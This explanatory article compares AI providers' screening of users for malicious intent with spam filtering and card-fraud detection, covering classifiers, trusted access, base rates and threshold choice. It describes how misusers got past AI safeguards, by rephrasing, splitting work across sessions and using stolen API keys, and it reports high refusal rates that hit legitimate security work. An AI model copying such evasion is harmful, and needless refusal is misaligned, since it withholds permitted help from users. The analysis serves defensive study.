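# What fraud and spam detection teach about screening AI users for malicious intent

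## What it means to screen users for malicious intent

An intent screen is an automated system that estimates whether a user is trying to cause harm. Companies that sell access to AI models use these screens to examine requests and account records. Based on the results, a company may withhold an answer, restrict or close an account, or pass information to the authorities. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both screen for misuse ranging from cyberattacks to work on biological weapons. Email providers have filtered spam and banks have checked card payments in a similar way for decades, against spammers and fraudsters who change their methods to avoid detection.

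### Inferring intent from text, behaviour and identity

A provider can't observe a user's intent, so it has to infer it from the user's words, the account's history, and whatever the user has shown about who they are. This is hardest for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer can send that request to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them, but an attacker who has copied a company's code can falsely call it their own and send the same request to learn how to break in.

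OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares a model's responses to the same prompt from two users. The prompt asks for a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, in this case a published one in a widely used web-programming toolkit. An ordinary user gets a warning or a refusal, with an offer of safer help such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. A user whom OpenAI has vetted as a security defender gets the exploit. OpenAI is therefore using identity as a proxy for intent. The wording of the request still matters, because the model refuses when the vetted defender asks it to run the exploit against a live website, a task that OpenAI reserves for a more permissive model and more closely verified customers.

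Anthropic makes the same distinction when explaining the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. Breaking into a system, raising one's privileges there and writing exploits can be crimes or a hired security tester's ordinary work, depending on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Anthropic could not yet establish this reliably, so it chose to block such requests for Fable 5 altogether. The October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* collects this evidence from people who apply for fewer restrictions. Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and attest to their own security controls. Anthropic also considers whom the work ultimately serves. Programmes like this, which give verified users capabilities that the general public does not get, are called trusted access.

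Each kind of evidence can mislead. An account's identity can be stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The hacktivist rotated the keys so that the traffic blended with that of their rightful owners. Text can also look innocuous when the user's purpose is not. A buyer at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to obtain goods for Russian defence customers in breach of European trade controls. The work consisted of price quotations, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic acknowledges that each request looked mundane by itself.

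### The layers of an AI provider's safeguards

Providers do not rely on a single check. A harmful request meets several in turn, starting with the model.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model before release to decline certain requests. The model then applies that training to whatever the conversation contains. Users who want the forbidden help look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to provide help its safeguards are meant to block. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing behind the company's September 2026 model, OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its other biological safeguards so that the layers are less likely to fail on the same input. OpenAI also trained a stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

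Classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories (here, permitted and forbidden), run alongside the model during the conversation. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models instructed or specially trained to detect particular violations. They have to read trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) without adding much cost or obstructing harmless use. To limit cost, OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether a message touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides what kind of threat, if any, the response represents and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system holds back the text until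 another check confirms or dismisses the suspicion. Anthropic can also give the model extra instructions to steer its answer instead of blocking it.

Reviewing accounts after the fact can reveal patterns that no single message shows. At OpenAI, accounts that pass a set level of risk go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person, who may look for signs such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, tighten blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the account. Anthropic summarizes each interaction and searches the summaries for patterns across the account, which can expose an automated propaganda operation whose individual posts look unremarkable. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. These figures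 cover every breach of the company's terms, including use from countries it does not serve, so they don't measure how many people meant harm.

Human investigators take the remaining cases. They compare accounts, follow hacker forums and take tips from outside. One group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and divided the work among many sessions so that none showed its full purpose. Anthropic's automated safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through, and the company identified the programme and banned the accounts only after an internal investigation. In another case, journalists and researchers tipped off Anthropic about a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic. After removing the account, the company built new automated detections based on the operator's habits.

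### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier usually gives each case a score that rises with the estimated probability that the case is malicious. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every case that scores above it. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 requests are malicious.

| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
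| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of malicious cases that the screen flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four flags therefore fall on innocent cases, even though the screen flags only one innocent case in twenty. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier.

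Lowering the threshold catches more malicious cases but also flags more innocent ones. Anthropic describes this choice as a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that it blocks to miss fewer dangerous ones. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and accepted that a request would have to look very clearly safe to get through.

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing whether each case was malicious or innocent. That recorded verdict is the case's label. A classifier learns from labels, and its operator uses them to measure its performance. A bank eventually hears from many of the customers whose cards thieves have used. An AI provider seldom gets an equivalent report, because the owner of a hacked server rarely knows which model, if any, the attacker used. To test its misuse monitor, OpenAI therefore assembles examples from difficult real traffic,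 past investigations and synthetic conversations, and has experts check them. OpenAI can use these examples to see how the monitor handles hard cases, but not to measure its precision in daily use, where the mix of malicious and innocent requests is different.

Labels also go out of date. Drift is a change over time in the data, or in what counts as malicious, that makes an old model less accurate. Attackers change the data when they adopt new wording or tools. The provider's own policy can change what counts as malicious. For example, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find software weaknesses that other widely available models can find, and to refuse to find any others. As those models improve, the classifier should start to allow some requests that it was right to block before, even though the requests and the users are the same.

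### Why spam and payment fraud are the natural comparison

Computer scientists grouped these problems together before AI companies began screening their users. *The Future of Misuse Detection*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, traces one line of research on detecting attacks and insider abuse back to 1983, and names spam, phishing and transaction fraud detection as related uses of AI. It lists difficulties that any bank's fraud department would recognize, including too many false positives and false negatives, and profiles of normal behaviour that keep changing. According to the article, better AI is unlikely to remove these difficulties, since attackers can use the same tools to imitate legitimate behaviour.

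Screening AI users resembles fraud detection partly because the targets are rare. A provider looks for a few weapons developers among many programmers and students, much as a fraud detector looks for a few bad payments among many honest ones. Spam is a weaker comparison because it has at times made up most of the world's email, and filtering is easier when half the messages are bad than when one in a thousand is.

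Spam does share the second feature, an adaptive adversary, meaning an opponent who observes the screen's decisions and changes behaviour to avoid being flagged. A spammer can see which messages arrive, and a thief can see which payments clear. The user of an AI model learns from each refusal and can rephrase the request, split it up or open another account. This separates all three fields from medical diagnosis, for example, where the disease does not change in response to test results.

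Mistakes also harm customers. A payment system that wrongly declines a card embarrasses an honest shopper, and a mail filter can bury a job offer. The AI users most exposed to such mistakes are those whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. In OpenAI's own tests of defensive work, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard safeguards and 92% with the settings OpenAI gives trusted defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the system may also interrupt legitimate tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

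### A frozen model and a maintained system

The history of fraud and spam detection raises the question of whether AI providers' intent screens will lose accuracy as the users they target learn to avoid them. Losing accuracy can mean two different things here, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

The claim that a classifier decays can mean that a frozen model, one that nobody alters after its release, gets worse. Researchers can test this by measuring the old version on cases from each later month. The claim can also mean that a maintained system gets worse. Such a system includes the classifier in service and the people who retrain it, move its threshold, add rules and investigate what it missed. To test this, researchers have to track the performance of whatever version is running at the time. A frozen model might fail within months while the maintained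 system holds steady, provided that somebody keeps funding the work.

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of a fixed set of cybersecurity attacks, and Astra refused 91.5%. On high-risk biology, the older model refused 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. Automated attackers had built the prompts to defeat earlier models, as OpenAI points out, and the tests left out the classifiers that surround the models in service. The results show that new training can make a model resist known attacks. They don't show that the older model's defenses weakened over time, or how fast, because nobody tested it on a succession of later attacks.

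Maintaining a screening system can also shift harm onto innocent users instead of preventing it. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol with their safeguards on. Astra's recall was higher, as it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its false positive rate was also higher, at 4.7% of benign requests compared with 1%. A provider that answered every new attack by refusing more could keep its recall high for years while service to innocent users deteriorated. Judging a maintained system therefore requires both rates, as well as the resources needed to maintain them. For Astra, one measured portion of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of processing on high-end chips, not counting the computing that the attacking models needed.

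## How spam filters and payment fraud detectors fared against adapting criminals

### An early filter that learned from examples

The first spam filters mostly relied on hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham recalls spending about six months on them. One rule that flagged any email containing the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and 1.2% of his innocent mail. The last few percent of spam was very hard to catch this way, and stricter rules flagged more innocent mail.

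Graham then wrote a filter that learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 innocent ones. It counted how often each word appeared in the two collections, including words in the headers, the technical lines that record an email's sender and route. It used these counts to estimate the probability that an email containing a given word was spam, which was 0.99 for "sexy". The code for bright red text was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term, and a person writing rules could easily have missed it.

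For each new email, the filter took the fifteen words whose probabilities lay furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

P(spam) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

With only two words, scoring 0.97 and 0.99, the combined spam probability is 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. The filter treated anything above 90% as spam. The method is called naive Bayes because it applies Bayes' rule as if each word were an independent piece of evidence. Graham also counted every word in his innocent mail twice, which made the filter less likely to flag an innocent message.

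The filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and at first flagged no innocent mail. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003), a follow-up talk, reported that an improved version had let through 4 of about 1,750 spams in a month. By then Graham had found five false positives among about 7,740 legitimate emails, a rate of 0.06%, though he thought the sample too small to trust. All of these results came from filters trained and tested on one programmer's mail. An earlier naive Bayes filter by two other researchers caught only 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. They trained it on a few hundred messages and ignored the headers.

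Graham did not consider the problem solved, because "spam evolves". He compared most earlier techniques to pesticides that breed resistant insects. He had more hope for a filter that kept learning, since a spammer who disguises a word by swapping a letter for a digit creates a new word that innocent senders almost never use. He predicted that the spam most likely to survive would be a short, neutral note with a link. One of the four that got through the next winter fit that description. Its sender claimed to have finished a homepage and asked him to look at it. He expected few people to respond to such bland advertisements, and hoped spammers would eventually find them unprofitable to send.

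### From the words to the sender

Spammers soon began padding their messages with innocent words. Graham had expected this, which is partly why his filter used only the fifteen most telling words in a message. If a filter weighs every word, a long passage of ordinary text can outweigh the sales pitch.

He also thought padding would work better against a filter shared by many people. A spammer could run a copy of the filter and adjust a message until it passed. One company was already offering to check whether SpamAssassin, a popular shared filter, would block a customer's mailings. If every recipient's filter had learned from different mail, the spammer would have to send a test mailing for every small change. The big email services still came to rely heavily on central filtering. AI providers' screens are shared in the same way, though users can't download a copy to test against.

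In the mid-2000s, spammers moved their text into images, which left almost no words for word-counting filters to analyze. Filter makers added software to read text in images or recognize repeated images. Spammers responded by tilting the letters, speckling the background and changing a few pixels in each copy.

Email providers came to give more weight to who sent a message. Reputation systems track how much spam has come from a server or domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. Authentication makes it harder for spammers to escape that record by forging someone else's address. Under one standard, SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Under another, DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. Neither proves that a message is wanted, and a spammer can authenticate a domain they have just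 bought. But a new domain has no good reputation, so the spammer has to build one or break into an account that already has one.

Providers also learn from recipients who press the "report spam" button. *Displacing big data*, a study by Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton of how criminals get around automated detection, describes two side effects. First, spam used to mean unsolicited bulk email, but now it means whatever users don't want in their inbox that day. Providers must exempt boarding passes and electricity bills, or a few careless reports could block them for everybody. Second, spammers vote on their own messages, so providers have built systems to detect the false votes.

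### The game between filter and spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) analyses how padding affects a naive Bayes filter and how the filter's maker could respond. Existing methods for coping with drift assumed that the data changed for reasons unrelated to the classifier, but spam changes because of the filter. The paper therefore models the contest as a game, with costs and gains for both players.

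The filter moves first, giving each word a weight equal to the logarithm of P(word | spam) / P(word | innocent), where P(word | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains the word. The weight is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in innocent messages. The filter adds up the weights, adjusts for how common spam is, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A message's gap is the amount by which its total exceeds the threshold.

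The spammer, who is assumed to know all the weights, then looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer can only add words. Each word costs one unit, and a delivered spam is worth 20. If a message has a gap of 6 and each of the most innocent-looking words lowers the total by 0.5, twelve added words will get it through, at a profit of 8. If the gap were 12, the spammer would need 24 words and would not bother.

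On the next move the filter's maker uses the fact that this disguise is predictable. For every email x′ that arrives, the new filter works out which original spam messages x the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_new(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′

An email with just enough innocent words to fall below the old threshold now looks suspicious. The calculation also helps innocent senders, because an email that resembles undisguised spam is now more likely to be innocent. A spammer who could easily have disguised it would have done so.

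Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. In a harder version of the game, the spammer could replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The results below are for a filter that treats blocking a legitimate email as ten times worse than missing a spam message.

| Filter and disguise | Spam missed, of 481 | Innocent mail flagged, of 2,412 |
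|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no disguise | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, words added | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, words added | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

When the spammer added up to 20 words to a message, the share of spam that the ordinary filter caught fell from 80% to zero. The adversary-aware filter recovered all of that loss, but it recovered only part of the loss when the spammer used synonyms.

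Real spammers are unlikely to do quite as well, because they rarely know a filter's exact weights. Hutchings and colleagues make the same point about laboratory attacks in general, and add that criminals may not be able to run enough tests to find out. The experiment also gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, because it knew the spammer's costs exactly and the spammer assumed that nobody had changed the filter.

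When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, it never settled down. The spammer added the most innocent-looking words, and the next filter learned that those words were common in spam. The spammer then switched to other words until the first ones looked innocent again, and went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, both well above that of an ordinary filter. The researchers still concluded that people would always have to step in, because real adversaries are resourceful and can invent moves the model doesn't include.

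### Where payment fraud went

Payment fraud, unlike spam, has a long public record of losses. UK Finance represents British banks and card companies, and its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) collects their figures. The losses below are in millions of pounds and include money that the banks later recovered.

| Type of fraud | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 36.9 | 16.3 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
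| Card details used remotely | 432.3 | 506.4 | 452.6 | 360.5 | 423.5 |
| Break-ins to online, mobile and telephone banking | 137.0 | 152.9 | 197.3 | 151.7 | 104.4 |
| Customers tricked into paying | no comparable data | no comparable data | 420.7 | 459.7 | 576.4 |

Chip cards largely ended card counterfeiting. The magnetic stripe on an older card holds fixed data, so a criminal who copies the stripe has a working duplicate. A chip uses a stored secret key to calculate a new code for each payment, so copying one code does not help with the next. UK Finance attributes the fall in counterfeiting since 2008 to the spread of chips in Britain and later abroad. Criminals still copy stripes, but typically use the copies in countries that have not yet upgraded their terminals.

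A chip gives no protection when a thief types a stolen card number into a website. In 2025, fraud through remote purchases like these cost about ninety times as much as fraud with counterfeit cards. Displacement happens when offenders move to another method, target or service after a defence blocks them. The totals are consistent with displacement but can't prove it, because online shopping was growing anyway and would have attracted thieves even without chips.

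European law then introduced strong customer authentication, which requires customers to confirm many electronic payments with two different kinds of evidence, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. British fraud losses on remote purchases fell by 29% between 2018 and 2023, though the fall began before regulators fully enforced the rule for online card payments in 2022. Losses have risen since. Criminals persuade customers to reveal their one-time passcodes, then use them to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. There were 3.2 million cases of remote purchase fraud in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2016, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits the extra checks with reducing the loss per case, even though criminals often get past them.

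The wider European record is similar. In the December 2025 edition of their joint report on payment fraud, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank found that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, especially with cards (EBA, 2025). They also found that fraud in which criminals manipulate the payer was growing and would need new defences. Total losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but remained at about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

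Behind these visible checks, banks and shops score each payment by comparing it with the cardholder's usual location, device, browser language and spending, and with patterns from earlier frauds. The bank may then let the payment through, ask the customer about it or refuse it. Published totals don't show how much of the effect on fraud comes from this scoring and how much from passcodes and other measures. In telephone banking, for example, UK Finance says that software which recognizes customers' voices has helped to prevent fraud, but also that fewer people now bank by phone.

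All of these defences are weaker when the real customer makes the payment. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending the money themselves. The password is correct, the phone is the customer's own, and the customer will often insist that the payment is genuine. British losses from this fraud rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, while losses from payments that customers had not authorised fell 5%. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), citing UK Finance, reports that authorised fraud losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, up 22% from a year earlier, while unauthorised losses fell another 2% to £343.5 million.

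The mix of scams within this category also changed. In some scams, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or supplier, and the criminal substitutes different account details. Banks can now check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer typed, and warn the customer if it does not. The share of authorised fraud losses from this kind of scam fell from more than half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses from scams in which the victim means to pay the criminal's account, for a fake investment for instance, rose 35% in 2025. A name check is little use against these scams because the money goes to the account the victim intended. Many investment scams also begin with small payments that look normal, and romance scams involve almost ten payments on average. Victims can take years to realize what has happened, so part of the 2025 increase comes from scams that began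 earlier.

Displacement has not cancelled out the banks' gains. Card fraud fell by about a third as a share of card spending between 2016 and 2025. Total losses from authorised and unauthorised fraud rose 6% between 2020 and 2025, much less than prices rose in Britain. But the fraud that remains can do more damage to each victim. The average investment scam in 2025 cost almost £15,000, and victims got back 48% of their losses, whereas banks refund almost all card fraud.

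### How criminals learn what a detector looks for

National totals don't show how individual criminals get past a check. Hutchings and colleagues collected examples of this from their own research on underground markets and other online crime, leaving some details vague to avoid helping offenders. The examples show how criminals adapt, but the researchers don't estimate how common adaptation is or how often each trick succeeds.

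Thieves who trade in fraudulently obtained airline tickets have adapted several times. Originally, they bought most of these tickets with stolen cards. They chose one-way flights and booked shortly before departure, so that the plane would leave before anyone could confirm the fraud. When fraud systems began to treat one-way bookings as a warning sign, thieves added return flights that nobody intended to take, which cost them nothing because the card wasn't theirs. As card checks improved further, some stopped using stolen cards and took over loyalty accounts, or stole travel agents' passwords for the booking systems.

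Other criminals imitate the customer. A tutorial in Russian told readers to set their computer's language and clock to match the cardholder's home state and not to shop when the cardholder would be asleep. Such guides also recommend connecting through an internet address near the victim's home. Behavioural scoring makes these precautions necessary, but careful thieves can also learn from it which behaviour to copy.

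Some thieves evade the scoring altogether. Some order something unremarkable, wait for the payment to clear, and then ask the shop to change the order to the goods they want. Others order by phone, since call centres often lack the checks that protect a website and have less data to check. Forum users also discussed applying for jobs at companies that sell fraud detection, or bribing their employees.

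Some criminals moved on to weaker targets, so a large company's own figures would have shown only an improvement. Ticket fraudsters advised one another to use small travel agencies that could not afford fraud detection. Small firms are also less able to absorb the losses, and some family businesses closed after repeated fraud.

Hutchings and colleagues call the contest a "Red Queen's race", after the character in *Through the Looking Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Each new warning sign can also catch honest customers. If an airline treats every last-minute booking as suspicious, it will inconvenience travellers with a family emergency as well as thieves. It may make more money by accepting some fraud than by turning customers away.

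### What decayed and what lasted

The fraud figures above come from maintained systems. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Pendlebury and colleagues measured how malware detectors fared without updates. They trained three published detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each month of the next two years. The dataset contained about 129,000 apps, roughly a tenth of them malicious.

All three detectors became less accurate over time. The researchers measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Earlier studies had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99, but the frozen detectors averaged between roughly 0.3 and 0.65 over the two years. Part of the difference came from flaws in the earlier tests, which often mixed apps from different dates, so detectors could train on malware newer than the samples they were tested on. Many had also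 used an unrealistically high share of malware. Regular retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it required people to label new apps. The experiment can't show how much of the decline came from malware writers trying to avoid detection, since ordinary changes in Android software also make old training data less useful.

Maintained payment systems show no comparable decline. British banks and card companies count both the card fraud they stop and the card fraud that succeeds. By these figures, they stopped 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025. The figures don't include honest payments they refused, so part of the improvement may have come from being stricter with everyone.

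Banks also have advantages that a spam filter on a home computer lacked. They or the shops they serve usually bear the losses from fraudulent card payments, so they have a reason to keep paying for better detection. Customers who dispute payments give banks labelled examples of fraud. As Hutchings and colleagues point out, a business knows far more about how its customers normally behave than a criminal can find out.

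Chip cards lasted because they don't need retraining when thieves change their habits. A copied card fails without the secret key, however normal the purchase looks, so thieves had to find payments that did not use the chip. Passcodes proved less durable because thieves can talk customers into reading them out, which is impossible with the key inside a chip.

The spam trade also relied on banks that were hard to replace. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues followed links from three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised shops. Spammers could cheaply replace web addresses and servers that were shut down, but just a few banks handled the card payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and software in the study. A shop that lost its bank had to persuade another to take it on, and few were willing.

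That study identified the weak point but did not test what would happen if someone attacked it. *Priceless* (2012), by many of the same researchers, examined what happened after brand owners began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks. Banks closed the merchant accounts involved, and some sellers struggled to find new ones. When a filter blocked a message, the spammer could rewrite it within minutes and send it again. A spammer without a bank could still reach inboxes but had no easy way to take customers' money.

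## Deciding what to flag and where to set the threshold

### Intent, topic or answer

A spam filter looks for mail the recipient doesn't want, and a card-fraud detector looks for payments the cardholder didn't make. The target of an intent screen is less obvious. It can flag requests by what the user seems to intend, by whole topic, such as virology, or by how much harm the answer could do.

A judgement of intent can depend on small changes in wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, gives an example from o3, a model the company had trained to refuse requests that seemed malicious. Two prompts asked for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. Neither revealed what the user wanted the information for. o3 supplied a full specification when the prompt read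 like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

Flagging a topic avoids this weakness, since a question about a virus is still about a virus however the user explains it. But students, nurses and vaccine researchers also ask about viruses, and banning the topic would turn them all away.

In August 2025, OpenAI moved to judging the model's answer by whether it would make a harmful act materially easier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), under the older method the model either helped as fully as it could or refused outright. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to produce "safe-completions", which give as much help as the safety policy permits. For example, GPT-5 may outline well-known ways that thieves steal cars but may not give instructions for using them.

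OpenAI first trained the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something safer. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a reward strengthens those that score well. One grading model scores an answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

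r = h × s

In a hypothetical example, a detailed bomb recipe might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that points to safer alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model learns to give this last kind of response because its reward is the highest.

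To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, but slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. Mistakes were also less serious on a set of 620 biology prompts, where a grading model judged that 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. That comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the training, because GPT-5 is more capable than o3 and differs from it in many other ways.

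Safe-completions reduce the need to guess who is asking by giving everyone the same answer, so GPT-5 withholds the figures in the pyrogen example from a licensed fireworks technician as well as from a bomber. Giving the technician more requires evidence of identity, which trusted access programmes collect. Stated intent still matters under the policy. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. This stops careless or impulsive users, but not careful attackers, who will keep their intent to themselves.

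The provider still has to draw a line, now between general and operational help, and users can try to cross it gradually. Yuan and colleagues describe attackers who start with a respectable pretext, such as coursework, and then press for materials, quantities and working code. Some later research has kept the older boundary. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the decision to refuse in place but steers the model toward explaining the refusal and offering a constructive alternative. This makes mistaken refusals less frustrating without reducing how often they happen.

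### Why most flags are false when misuse is rare

A screen for any rare misuse will mostly flag innocent people unless its false positive rate is extremely low. In an invented example, a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. A screen with 95% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate would correctly flag 95 of them, but it would also flag about 5,000 innocent conversations. If a second stage checks those flags and keeps 90% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones, about 86 true flags and 100 false ones remain.

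| | Malicious | Innocent | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| Flagged by both stages | 85.5 on average | about 100 | about 46% |

The first stage is not a poor classifier. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, gives the same false positive rate, 0.05%, for Gmail's spam filter, which missed 0.1% of spam. If half of all incoming mail were spam, more than 99.9% of that filter's flags would be correct. The difference comes from the base rate, as the general formula shows:

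precision = (b × R) / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

Here b is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. When b is tiny, better recall hardly changes precision. If the first stage caught all 100 malicious conversations, its precision would still be about 2%. Halving its false positive rate would nearly double precision, to 3.7%. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because a screen that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

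The second stage raises precision to 46% only if its errors are independent of the first stage's, meaning that it clears innocent conversations the first stage wrongly flagged as reliably as it clears innocent conversations in general. That is optimistic, since two classifiers may well flag the same vaccine researcher's question. If the second stage kept 20% of the false flags instead of 2%, about 1,000 would remain and precision would fall to about 8%. Even when the second stage works, it lowers recall from 95% to 85.5%.

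Axelsson made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by two break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 and raised one false alarm per 100,000 innocent records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. With one false alarm per 1,000 innocent records, about 2% would be correct.

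Axelsson expected security staff to ignore an alarm that was so often wrong. He had no experiments on security staff to cite, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He also compared his target with published tests of real detectors. Several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times above that target, though the best came close to it.

An AI provider can tolerate a first stage with 2% precision, where 98 of every 100 flags are wrong, if that stage only sends conversations to a second classifier. Unlike a human reviewer, the classifier won't start dismissing flags because most of them are false. Banning accounts on the first stage's flags alone would be indefensible.

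### Weighing a false flag against a miss

How high to set the threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a case is malicious. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of flagging an innocent case. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of missing a malicious one. Flagging is cheaper when

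p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Graham's spam filter flagged mail with more than a 90% probability of being spam, which fits this rule for someone who considers losing a real email nine times as bad as finding a spam in the inbox. Gmail also favors letting some spam through because, Bursztein explains, its users hate to miss an important message but don't mind deleting an occasional spam. For account recovery he recommends the opposite priority, turning away some rightful owners to avoid letting a hacker in. He also warns that each further reduction in one kind of error tends to cause a larger increase in the other. In his made-up example, cutting wrongly rejected owners from 0.3% to 0.2% raises break-ins from 0.3% to 0.42%, but cutting them further to 0.1% raises break-ins to 2%.

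Banks can put monetary values into the rule. The average fraudulent remote purchase in Britain cost £132 in 2025. If refusing an honest customer costs the bank £8 (an invented figure) in lost profit and goodwill, it should block a £132 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds about 6%, and a £2,000 purchase when it exceeds 0.4%. The bank can check these estimates against millions of past payments, and it will rarely lose much more than the payment.

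The rule works only if p is an accurate probability at the base rate in live traffic. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and innocent conversations, more than 99.9% of the first-stage flags in the earlier example would be correct. A provider that interpreted its scores as if live traffic had the same mix would block thousands of innocent users a day while believing that nearly all of them were malicious.

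A more serious problem arises when a miss could contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose a false flag costs £1. If a miss costs £1,000, the provider should flag any conversation with a probability of malice above 0.1%. If a miss costs £100,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000, which is the base rate in the example, so an average conversation would be borderline before the provider knew anything about its content. If a miss costs £10 million, the provider should block everything except conversations that look about a hundred times safer than average. Anthropic's wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5 comes close to this in the areas it covers.

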